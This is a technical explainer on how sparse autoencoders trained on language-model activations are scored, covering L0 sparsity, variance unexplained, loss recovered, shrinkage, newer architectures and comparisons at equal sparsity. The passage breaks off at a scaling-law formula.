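# How sparse autoencoders are scored: variance unexplained, loss recovered and L0 sparsity

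## What a sparse autoencoder is and how its sparsity is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a language model to make that state readable. A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, every layer reads from and adds to one running vector per token, called the residual stream, and researchers usually train SAEs on this vector. The SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise.

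Reading the activation vector one neuron at a time is simple but works poorly, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) also starts from this hypothesis. The directions have to overlap, which is tolerable as long as few features are present at once. If this is right, activations should be described using directions rather than neurons, with more directions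 than neurons and only a few active on any token.

"Feature" here means a property that the language model represents. The SAE's units are called latents, and a latent may or may not capture a feature. Many papers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that latents capture features instead of testing whether they do.

### The equations and the three scores

Write x for an activation and z for the list of latent activations, whose length is the SAE's width. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder computes

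z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

and the decoder turns the latents back into an approximation of the activation:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The matrices W and the offsets b are learned. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone, so a latent is either off (exactly zero) or on with some positive strength. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

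where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations times a coefficient λ. The penalty has a loophole. Halve every latent and double every decoder column, and the reconstruction stays the same while the penalty drops by half. Bricken's team closed it by holding each column at length one.

Researchers normally report three scores for a trained SAE. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. Replacing the model's activation with zeros increases its next-token prediction loss, and loss recovered is the share of that increase avoided by using the SAE's reconstruction instead of zeros. L0 is the number of non-zero latents on a token, averaged over tokens. None of these scores needs labels, which is useful because nobody has a list of a language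 model's true features.

### How Anthropic first used them

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a very small transformer, with one layer, a residual stream of 128 numbers and an MLP layer (the block that follows attention) of 512 neurons. They trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from the MLP neurons, not the residual stream, with widths from 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of the analysis concerns one SAE with 4,096 latents, called A/1. One of its latents fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5.

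A/1 recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP layer provides, and an SAE with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. The team asked readers to take these numbers with "a significant grain of salt". They plotted L0 against the loss of the model running on reconstructions, to show how much the loss increased with each gain in sparsity. They had also tried to replace these two measures with a single score, based on the total information needed to describe the data through the SAE. They abandoned it because runs with an L0 in the hundreds and low error could score better than sparser runs, and because the score did not generally match how interpretable the latents seemed.

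One of the authors scored 412 slices of activation range from 162 latents and neurons on a 14-point rubric, without knowing which were latents and which were neurons. The median neuron scored 0, which means the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median slice of a latent scored 12. One annotator is limited evidence, but the gap is very wide, and the team wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgement. They used the numerical metrics mainly to guide training between inspections.

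Seven months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The team trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. All three had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance, which is an FVU of at most 0.35. The team chose its training settings by the training loss, which it called a useful proxy provided that λ was reasonable. These figures are not targets for other SAEs, because a 512-neuron layer in a toy model and the middle of a production model differ in nearly everything that affects the scores.

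### Counting L0 and training for it

Researchers measure L0 by running the model on a sample of text, encoding each activation with the SAE, and averaging the number of nonzero entries in z. For example, three tokens with 40, 60 and 200 active latents give an L0 of 100. A latent with an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one with an activation of 50. L0 also depends on the activation function used during measurement, which can differ from the one used in training. Gao and colleagues raised or lowered the L0 of trained SAEs by replacing this function, without retraining.

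Gradient descent cannot minimise this count directly. It adjusts each parameter according to how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss. Lowering a latent from 3.0 to 2.9 leaves the count unchanged, and the count drops by one only when the latent reaches zero. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) give the same reason in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* for evaluating with L0 but not training on it.

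The L1 penalty is the usual substitute for L0. Its slope is the same for every active latent, however strong, so it pushes them all down equally and drives the weak ones to zero. But L1 tracks L0 only loosely. One latent at 50 has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 50, while a hundred latents at 0.1 have an L0 of 100 and an L1 of 10. The LessWrong post *faithful vs interpretable sparse autoencoder evals* warns about both cases and calls L1 at best "a proxy for a proxy" of interpretability.

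Raising λ lowers L0, but researchers can't predict L0 from λ alone. The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations, and Templeton and colleagues note that their value of 5 is meaningful only under their own normalisation. To get an L0 of 50 from an L1-trained SAE, researchers have to train several with different values of λ and measure the L0 of each. Whether there is a correct L0 to aim for is a separate dispute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) opened it in *Sparse but Wrong*, arguing that the wrong L0 yields latents that mix features.

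### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also distorts the latents that survive it. Take an SAE with a single latent whose decoder direction has length one, and an activation that lies along that direction with strength a. If the latent takes the value z, the squared error is (a − z)² and the training loss is

(a − z)² + λz

The derivative with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ. Setting it to zero gives z = a − λ/2. With a = 5 and λ = 2, the best value is 4. Setting z = 5 gives no error but a penalty of 10, while z = 4 gives an error of 1 and a penalty of 8, for a lower total of 9. Training therefore pushes z below the value that would give a perfect reconstruction, an effect called shrinkage.

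The formula holds only when a is larger than λ/2. Below that, the best value is zero, which is how the penalty produces sparsity. Above it, every latent loses the same absolute amount, so weaker latents lose a larger share of their strength. At λ = 2, a latent with a strength of 50 keeps 98% of it, while one with a strength of 1.5 keeps a third.

In a real SAE thousands of overlapping directions are learned together, and the neat subtraction no longer applies exactly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore measure the effect on whole reconstructions. They find the factor γ such that dividing every reconstruction by γ makes the squared error as small as possible. An unbiased SAE has γ = 1, and a smaller value means shrinkage. (The single latent above, which gives 4 for 5, has γ = 0.8.)

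Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested individual latents for shrinkage. They ran the encoder, recorded which latents were active, and froze the decoder and that list. They then searched for the positive values of those latents that minimised the reconstruction error. If an SAE had no shrinkage, the new values should scatter around the old ones. For SAEs trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the values rose on average. For SAEs trained with TopK, which has no such penalty, the values showed no upward bias and moved less.

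The procedure improved reconstruction and prediction loss for both kinds of SAE, but it closed only part of the gap between the two. Shrinkage is therefore only part of the harm the L1 penalty does. Rajamanoharan's group similarly concluded that scaling shrunken latents back up does not necessarily repair an SAE, because the penalty may already have led it to learn worse encoder and decoder directions.

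### TopK, Gated and JumpReLU

Three designs separate the decision to switch a latent on from the value it takes. Suppose four latents have decoder directions at right angles to each other, and the activation has strengths 5, 3, 1 and 0.2 along them. An L1 penalty with λ = 2 gives 4, 2, 0 and 0, so the two strongest latents stay on, but their values are each 1 too low.

TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, the result is 5, 3, 0 and 0. The training loss is the squared error alone, so nothing shrinks the latents that are kept, and L0 is k. However, every token gets exactly k latents, whether it is a comma or a dense technical term. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that ideally the constraint would apply to the average number of latents per token instead.

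JumpReLU uses a threshold θ. A latent above θ passes through at full value, and one at or below it becomes zero. With θ = 2, the four strengths again give 5, 3, 0 and 0. But on a token where the strengths are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.2, JumpReLU keeps none, while TopK still keeps two. The number of active latents can therefore vary with the token's content. θ is hard to learn because the jump blocks the gradient, just as the L0 count does. Developers therefore use an approximate gradient, for example a straight-through estimator, which supplies an artificial slope where the true one is missing.

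A Gated SAE, introduced by Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, splits the encoder into two paths. The gate determines which latents are on, and the other path estimates how strong they are. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. Because the gate's on-off step passes no gradient, the penalty acts on the positive part of the step's inputs. An extra loss term trains the gate to turn on latents that help reconstruct the activation, by measuring how well those same positive values reconstruct it through a frozen copy of the decoder.

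The two paths share their directions and differ only in scale and offset, which adds two parameters per latent. With this sharing, a gated encoder is mathematically equivalent to a linear encoder followed by JumpReLU, though the training differs. Which of the three reconstructs best at a given L0 has to be found by comparing SAEs, and it depends on more than shrinkage.

### Dead latents and nominal width

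An SAE's width is its total number of latents, many of which may never fire. Training adjusts a latent mostly through the tokens on which it is active, so one that has stopped firing tends to stay off. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that definition, about 2% of the latents in their 1-million-latent SAE were dead, compared with 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one. The largest SAE therefore had about 12 million live latents, roughly 11 times as many as the smallest, although it was 32 times as wide.

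Most dead latents can be avoided. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they did nothing to prevent it. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent at first detects the direction it writes, and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. In their largest SAE, with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, only 7% were dead. That leaves about 15 million alive, more than in the Anthropic SAE that was twice as wide. A year earlier, Bricken and colleagues had used a cruder method. At four points in training, they reset the latents that had stopped activating and pointed them toward inputs the SAE was reconstructing badly.

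Two such percentages may not be comparable, because they can use different definitions of "dead". The test for A/1 used 100 million examples, ten times Templeton's sample. A latent that fires at random about once in 20 million tokens has a 60% chance of looking dead over 10 million tokens and less than a 1% chance over 100 million.

Not every live latent is useful, so a low count of dead latents can make an SAE look more fully used than it is. In A/1, 168 latents were dead and another 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million, and the team excluded both groups, 11% of the total, from its analysis. According to a later note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, such rare latents took up most of the capacity of very wide SAEs. Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, trained an SAE of 16,384 latents on another one-layer model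 and found none that were truly dead. But about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and removing them lowered loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

Dead latents can distort other measurements as well. Feature absorption is a fault in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent fires instead. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a write-up of a benchmark suite for SAEs, reports that ReLU SAEs at first seemed less prone to absorption than other designs. After the developers improved the training, the ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. The developers believe a high share of dead latents had caused the earlier result.

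### What a mean L0 hides

L0 is the sum of the latents' firing rates, where a latent's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active. Very different SAEs can have the same L0. A latent that fires on every token adds 1 to L0 but does not help distinguish one token from another. If an SAE has an L0 of 50 and ten such latents, only 40 of the latents active on a typical token carry information specific to that token.

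The problem grows as L0 approaches the length of the activation vector. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE on GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 numbers, with 2,048 latents and k = 512. The average latent therefore fired 25% of the time, and they found that many fired far more often than one would want. These latents even scored well on one of their interpretability tests, because it is easy to predict when a latent will fire if it fires nearly all the time.

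An average over tokens can also hide rare extremes. Nanda's SAE had nearly 10,000 ultra-rare latents, each of which fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, so together they added less than 1 to its L0. But their encoder directions were almost identical, so they tended to fire together, and on one input 95% of them, more than 9,000 latents, were active at once. A histogram of L0 by token would show that input, and a histogram of firing rates by latent would show the cluster of ultra-rare latents. Bricken and colleagues plotted firing rates this way, on a logarithmic scale, and used the histogram as a guide throughout training.

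## Measuring fidelity: variance unexplained and loss recovered

L0 measures how many latents an SAE uses, but an SAE can use very few and still reconstruct the activation poorly. The other two scores, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and loss recovered, measure the quality of the reconstruction. Both are ratios, and much of the confusion about them comes from their denominators.

### Variance unexplained has more than one formula

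Write xₙ for the activation on token n, x̂ₙ for its reconstruction and μ for the mean activation over the whole sample. The standard formula divides the total squared error by the total variance:

FVU = Σ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / Σ‖xₙ − μ‖²

An SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly scores 0 on variance unexplained, and one that outputs the mean activation on every token scores 1. Variance explained, also written R², is one minus this score.

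SAELens, a software library for SAEs, and the SAEBench benchmark suite used a different formula. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, publicised the difference after another researcher, Josh Engels, had pointed it out to him. The two tools computed a ratio for each token and then averaged the ratios over the N tokens:

(1/N) Σ ( ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / ‖xₙ − μ‖² )

Suppose one token from a larger sample has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 10, and another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. The standard formula gives 10.5/101, or 10.4%. The per-token ratios are 10% and 50%, which average 30%. A third token almost at the mean, with a squared distance of 0.01 and a squared error of 0.5, raises the standard FVU only to 10.9% but raises the average of ratios to 1,687%.

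The standard formula gives more weight to tokens far from the mean, while the variant counts every token equally. Heimersheim could not think of a natural quantity that the variant measures. Still, the two were roughly proportional across the SAEs he checked, although the factor differed between layers. Either formula therefore usually works for ranking SAEs trained on the same layer, as long as the same one is used throughout. A third version computes an FVU for each coordinate of the activation and averages them. Unlike the other two, it depends on the choice of coordinate axes.

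Some readers thought the per-token average was a bug, and Heimersheim contacted SAEBench's developers about replacing it or offering both formulas. According to SAEBench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the code is still changing, and a separate branch with fixed dependencies reproduces the original paper's results. Anyone quoting a variance figure from these tools should therefore give the formula, or at least the code version.

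Preprocessing also affects the score. Before training the SAE or measuring its error, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI take each activation vector, subtract the average of its entries, and scale the result to length one. They then divide the SAE's mean squared error by the error of always predicting the mean activation, and call the result normalized MSE. This is the standard FVU computed on the rescaled activations. On raw activations, a vector ten times as long as another can contribute a hundred times as much squared error for the same percentage error. Scaling removes that difference, so OpenAI's figures can't be compared directly with an FVU measured on raw activations.

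### How much variance a crude method explains

The mismatch between the formulas had distorted one of Heimersheim's own results. He wanted to know whether a high variance explained is evidence that activations are sums of sparse features, so he tried k-means clustering, which doesn't assume that they are. K-means sorts activations into a fixed number of groups and replaces each activation with the average of its group. It works like an SAE with an L0 of 1, since each token gets only one cluster.

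He ran it on two layers of Pythia-70M, a small open model whose activations have 512 numbers, with as many clusters as the SAEs had latents (about 4,000 or 16,000). At first he reported that clustering explained "up to 90%" of the variance and that only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it. But he had scored the clusters with the standard formula and taken the SAEs' scores from Neuronpedia, which used the per-token average. When he scored both with the same formula, clustering explained 72–87%, about as much as basic SAEs and less than the better ones, which often exceed 90%.

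The corrected figure is still high for a method that doesn't break activations into parts. An SAE explaining 80% of the variance at such a layer is no reason by itself to believe in sparse features. Heimersheim thought the corrected result was not evidence for or against SAEs.

Clustering probably does so well because the variance is concentrated in a few directions. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, measures this with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. If all 512 directions had equal variance, the ratio would be 512. In layer 3 of Pythia-70M, one of the two layers Heimersheim used, it was about 4. A few thousand cluster centres can cover such a space fairly densely. The score may not even depend much on whether the language model has been trained. In *Automated Interpretability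 Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026), SAEs for transformers with random weights often reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs for trained transformers.

### What the reconstruction error contains

An FVU of 0.2 shows how large the error is but not what it contains. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the error has structure. They ran publicly released SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on about 247,000 activations and subtracted each reconstruction from its activation to get an error vector. They fitted the best linear map from activation to error vector on 150,000 of the activations, then measured how much of the error it predicted on the rest.

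The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. It would have predicted none if the error were noise unrelated to the activation. The error's squared length was even easier to predict, at 70–95%. The team inferred that the activation contains large linear subspaces that SAEs mostly fail to learn.

Shrinkage alone does not explain this result, because the linear map did more than stretch reconstructions that were too short. If it had only stretched them, its predictions would have pointed the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5.

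Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the map cannot predict "nonlinear error". Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.20 and the map predicts half of the error, so the nonlinear part is 0.10. A wider SAE might have an FVU of 0.15, with only a third of the error predictable, which again leaves 0.10. They found roughly this pattern in the middle layers of the Gemma models. At a fixed L0, the nonlinear part stayed about constant as the SAEs got wider by orders of magnitude, and all the improvement came from the linear part. If this trend continues, no increase in width will remove the nonlinear part, though in some other layers it did fall somewhat with width.

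A better encoder hardly helped either. The team froze an SAE's decoder and used a search algorithm to choose the latent activations for each token at the same L0. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error separately. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents scored about five points lower on an automated interpretability test. These gaps are small and come from the errors of a single SAE, so they are only weak evidence that the two parts differ in kind.

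The nonlinear part also affects the language model's performance. When the team added each part back to the reconstruction and ran the model on the result, both parts reduced the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

### Splicing and loss recovered

That last test relied on splicing, the procedure behind the loss recovered score. A researcher runs the language model on some text up to the layer where the SAE was trained, then replaces each token's activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it. The later layers run on the reconstructions as usual and produce a probability for every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text.

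Two more runs on the same text supply the reference points. One uses the intact model. The other replaces the activation with zeros, which is called zero ablation. Then

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_intact)

The score is 1 if splicing does no harm and 0 if it does as much harm as zeros.

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, the spliced model 2.2 and the zero-ablated model 12.0. Loss recovered is then 9.8/10, or 98%. If a milder baseline had a loss of 4.0, the same SAE would score 1.8/2, or 90%, with the same damage to the model. With the zero-ablation baseline, even an SAE that raised the loss from 2.0 to 3.0 would score 90%, although that increase means the model's typical probability for the correct token has fallen by almost two-thirds.

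The severity of zero ablation depends on where the SAE sits. Zeroing an MLP layer's output removes only that layer's contribution, and the rest of the residual stream still reaches later layers. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed about the token so far, including which token it is. Joseph Bloom, who trained a widely used set of SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, warned in *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* that the score "inflates the apparent quality" there. The 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported for an MLP layer therefore can't be ranked against a score in the high nineties for a residual stream.

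An SAE can score high on loss recovered and still make the model substantially worse. When OpenAI spliced its largest SAE, with 16 million latents, into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the resulting model's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Loss falls slowly as training compute increases, so a rise in loss that is tiny compared with the damage from zero ablation can be equivalent to losing most of the training compute.

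### Other ways to score the damage

The simplest alternative is to report the increase in loss without a baseline. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) reports a loss of 3.3 to 3.6 with reconstructions, depending on the layer, compared with 3.3 without them. Readers can see the damage directly, and nobody can improve the number by choosing a worse baseline. However, the increase is harder to compare between models, because an increase of 0.3 may matter much more in one than in another.

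Another option is to keep the ratio but change the baseline. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* proposes a "performance hit" measured against mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over the data. This has the advantage of matching the FVU, which also uses predicting the mean as its worst-case reference. The 2026 research log on Pythia models instead divides the increase in loss by the intact model's loss, and warns against comparing its scores with the usual ones.

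Gao and colleagues prefer equivalent compute, the measure behind the 10% figure. It is easy to interpret because researchers know roughly what a tenfold cut in training compute does to a model. But calculating it requires knowing how loss depends on compute for the model's family, which outside researchers seldom know for commercial models.

All of these still look only at the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the next word is "Paris". The intact model gives it 30%, with 60% on "London" and 10% on "Rome". The spliced model also gives "Paris" 30%, but has 10% on "London" and 60% on "Rome". The loss is identical, and loss recovered is 100%, although the model's favourite answer has changed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence catches this. With P for the intact model's probabilities and Q for the spliced model's, it is

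KL = Σ P log(P/Q)

summed over all possible next tokens. It is zero only when the two distributions agree completely, and in this example it is about 0.9.

In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) argues on these grounds that KL divergence is the better measure. One reader objected that an SAE may not need to be that faithful. In this reader's view, the SAE has probably lost something interesting if splicing makes the correct token much less likely, but shifts among the wrong tokens may be noise that is better ignored. The reader conceded that some confident mistakes are worth explaining too. KL divergence is the safer choice for someone who wants to know why a model gives a false answer.

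### Why the two scores can disagree

The FVU depends on the length of the error vector but not its direction, while the model's loss depends on both. If the SAE adds a small error δ to an activation, the loss changes by approximately g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss and points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. An error at right angles to g therefore barely changes the loss, while an error of the same length along g raises it the most.

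Gurnee tested how much the direction of SAE errors affects the model, using Bloom's SAEs and two million tokens. He replaced each activation with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the activation, so both substitutes had the same squared error. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, and the increase in loss showed a similar gap. Shrinkage did not explain the difference. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7.

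Individual results vary widely around the averages. When Gurnee drew 500 random points for a single token and repeated this for several tokens, many of the SAE's reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random point, and others did far more. This counts against a hopeful explanation from another reader, who had suggested that later layers read the activation along feature directions and filter out small disturbances elsewhere. Random noise would then mostly disappear, while an SAE that had learned the right directions would make its errors along them. Gurnee replied that SAE errors should then nearly always be worse than random ones.

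Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, questioned Gurnee's comparison. Gurnee's random points were equally likely to lie in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so much of the random error may lie in directions to which the model is insensitive. They therefore built two kinds of random error that resemble real variation: the difference between two real activations from other tokens, and the difference between two artificial activations drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as real ones.

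They first reproduced Gurnee's gap with his baseline. With their own baseline, random errors generally did about as much harm as the SAE's, although the match varied considerably between layers. In layer 6, which they studied most closely, the match was nearly exact for SAEs with a range of L0 values. So on average, SAE errors seem to do about as much harm as other errors that lie in the directions where activations normally vary. This explains most of the gap, but it does not make FVU a better guide to loss, because the harm still depends on the error's direction.

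Training choices can change that direction. Gao and colleagues found that among SAEs with the same type and L0, loss improved smoothly as squared error fell. The relationship differed between types, and TopK SAEs harmed the model's predictions less than the alternatives at the same squared error. End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output probabilities instead of the activation, and Lee and Heimersheim note that they generally combine a large squared error with a low KL divergence.

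A more recent design also scores worse on variance and better on loss. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on four layers of Pythia-1.4B. For each layer after the first, they predicted the activation from the previous selected layer with a linear map plus an offset, and trained the SAE only on the prediction error. To reconstruct a layer, they added the SAE's output to the prediction. These residualized SAEs explained 78.0–86.4% of the variance, compared with 82.3–90.2% for ordinary SAEs. Yet when they replaced all four layers and gave each SAE clean activations from the intact model, the residualized SAEs produced the lower loss at every sparsity level. At 320 active latents per layer, their loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model.

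In actual use, later SAEs receive activations that earlier replacements have already altered. Under those conditions, ordinary SAEs still did better on Pythia at the lowest L0, but residualized SAEs did better at 160 and 320 latents. On Gemma-2-9B, which the team tested only at 160 latents, residualized SAEs roughly halved the increase in loss, though it was still large, at 0.74 to 1.09. The comparison also slightly favors residualized SAEs, because a later layer's reconstruction draws on the latents of the earlier selected layers and so can use more latents than an ordinary SAE with the same L0.

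FVU and the change in loss can also disagree because FVU divides the squared error by the variance of the activations. The 2026 research log compared SAEs with eight active latents on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Variance explained was 80.7% in the smaller model and 96.1% in the larger one, but splicing raised the loss by 66% in the smaller model and 77% in the larger. The larger model's squared error per token was nearly four times as large, but its activations had 18 times the variance, so its FVU was lower. The difference in loss is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap and the SAEs were trained on only 10 million tokens. With 32 latents and ten times the training data, the larger model did better on loss. The denominator lowers the larger model's FVU regardless of which model does better on loss.

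Even within one model, the same error can affect the output more at one layer than at another, because later layers may amplify or dampen it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measured reconstruction quality and amplification separately. In Llama-3-8B, SAEs on later layers reconstructed the activations better, and the remaining layers also amplified the errors less. In GPT-2 small, the choice of layer made much less difference.

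## Comparing autoencoders at equal sparsity and across sizes

Variance unexplained and loss recovered both improve when an SAE uses more latents per token, so neither means much without the L0. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each token. Raising k from 32 to 128 cut the mean squared error from 1.35 to 0.89, with the same architecture, training data and width of 12,288 latents. Someone who saw only the errors could easily conclude that the SAE with the lower error came from a better method.

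To compare methods, researchers train several SAEs with each method at different L0 values and plot fidelity against L0. The best fidelity a method reaches at each L0 forms its sparsity–fidelity frontier. One method beats another if its frontier is better at every L0. If the frontiers cross, the better method depends on the desired L0.

### Running a fair comparison

The SAEs should differ only in method and L0. They need the same language model, layer and site (residual stream, MLP output or attention output), the same text, the same width and the same number of training tokens. Five or six SAEs per method, with L0 values from about 20 to 200, give a usable curve. With a sparsity penalty, the L0 values of two methods rarely match exactly, so Gao and colleagues joined neighbouring measurements with straight lines on logarithmic axes and read off the error at the L0 they wanted.

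Scores also depend on the evaluation text. When Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) tested their SAEs on several kinds of text in *Gemma Scope*, splicing raised the model's loss least on mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual dataset. Reconstruction error also started near zero and climbed quickly over the first few tokens of a sequence, so an SAE can look better on short snippets than on long documents. The DeepMind team used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and left out the special tokens that mark padding and the start and end of a text.

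A single factor can describe the gap between two curves only if they have the same shape. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* fits a curve to each method's results and concludes that Gated SAEs beat the baseline by a factor of about 2.7 in one dataset. When the post fitted a more flexible curve to data from three sites, the methods' curves differed in shape as well as scale, so describing the gap took two numbers.

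### Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with ReLU SAEs on a one-layer model, five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. A Gated SAE needs up to 50% more compute per training step, so they gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents. This matches compute instead of width, which favours the baseline. The Gated SAEs still had the better curve at every site tested, and at many sites they needed only half the L0 to recover the same share of the loss. However, part of the gap may be easy to close. ReLU SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents that add to L0 but hardly help the reconstruction, and the team acknowledged that pruning these latents after training might help the baseline.

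Gao's team at OpenAI compared SAEs with 32,768 latents. TopK had a lower error at a given L0 than ReLU and ProLU (another design with a threshold), and did about as well as Gated. Its advantage over ReLU grew with width. In the team's test on GPT-2 small, with 131,072 latents, TopK also had the best tradeoff between L0 and the spliced model's loss.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, then compared JumpReLU SAEs with Gated and TopK SAEs. They trained all three types with about 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens, at three sites in each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs raised the model's loss less than Gated SAEs did, and by the same amount as TopK SAEs or slightly less.

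Each of these comparisons came from the team that proposed the winning method. Both labs found a large gap between ReLU with an L1 penalty and the newer designs. The order among the three newer designs is less certain, because JumpReLU's lead over TopK is small and the published curves cover only one model.

### Gemma Scope and a comparison from 2026

Gemma Scope is DeepMind's public collection of more than 2,000 JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, including versions at different sparsity levels. Lieberum's team found that splicing in SAE reconstructions raised the loss more in the residual stream than at MLP or attention outputs, although FVU was roughly the same at all three sites. They suspect this is because a sublayer's output is only a small part of the residual stream, which is also why ablating it raises the loss less. The increase in loss therefore can't be used to tell which site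 has the better SAE.

The collection also includes residual-stream SAEs that range in width from 16,384 to 524,288 latents. The wider ones had better fidelity at a given L0. The narrowest was trained on 4 billion tokens and the others on 8 billion, which may explain a little of its disadvantage. Lieberum and colleagues warn that a wide SAE may use its extra latents to split one feature into several specialised ones, or to represent frequent combinations of features, rather than to find new features.

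In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) extended the collection to the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their sparsity penalty grows with the squared distance between the actual L0 and a target, so they could choose the L0 in advance, with targets from 10 to 150. They found the same pattern across sites. In the residual stream of the 1-billion-parameter model, higher L0 and greater width both improved fidelity. Neither had much effect on automated interpretability scores.

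In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) replaced the SAE's fixed activation function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, which adds only 20 parameters. They fine-tuned publicly released SAEs, holding each one's L0 close to its original value. Of 51 SAEs for Pythia-160m, 47 had lower reconstruction error afterward, three tied and one got slightly worse. For a ReLU SAE with an L0 of about 500, the error fell by 75% and the increase in the model's loss fell from 0.114 to 0.018. For a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 314, the error fell by only about 5%.

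Fine-tuning gives the new SAE extra training, which could make the comparison unfair. Yin and colleagues checked this by repeating the fine-tuning with the activation function frozen. A ReLU SAE with an L0 of about 122 started with an error of 0.0260. Its error fell to 0.0254 with the function frozen and 0.0169 with it trainable, so nearly all the gain came from training the activation function. The gain also depended heavily on L0, which is a good reason to report the whole curve of error against L0. At the smallest width, the error of ReLU SAEs fell by 25% at an L0 of about 40 and by 63% at about 336.

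### How error falls with width

Gao and colleagues studied scaling in two ways. First, they fixed a compute budget and looked for the lowest error achievable within it, even if the SAE would have improved with more training. That error followed a power law in compute, except for the smallest SAEs. Second, they trained each SAE until its error stopped falling, which gives the best result their method can reach at that width. On GPT-4, the number of tokens this required grew roughly as the width to the power 0.65, so an SAE ten times as wide needed about 4.5 times as many. This trend must break eventually, because otherwise the number of tokens per latent would approach zero.

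For SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4, they fitted a joint law for the normalized MSE, with n latents in total and k active:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)
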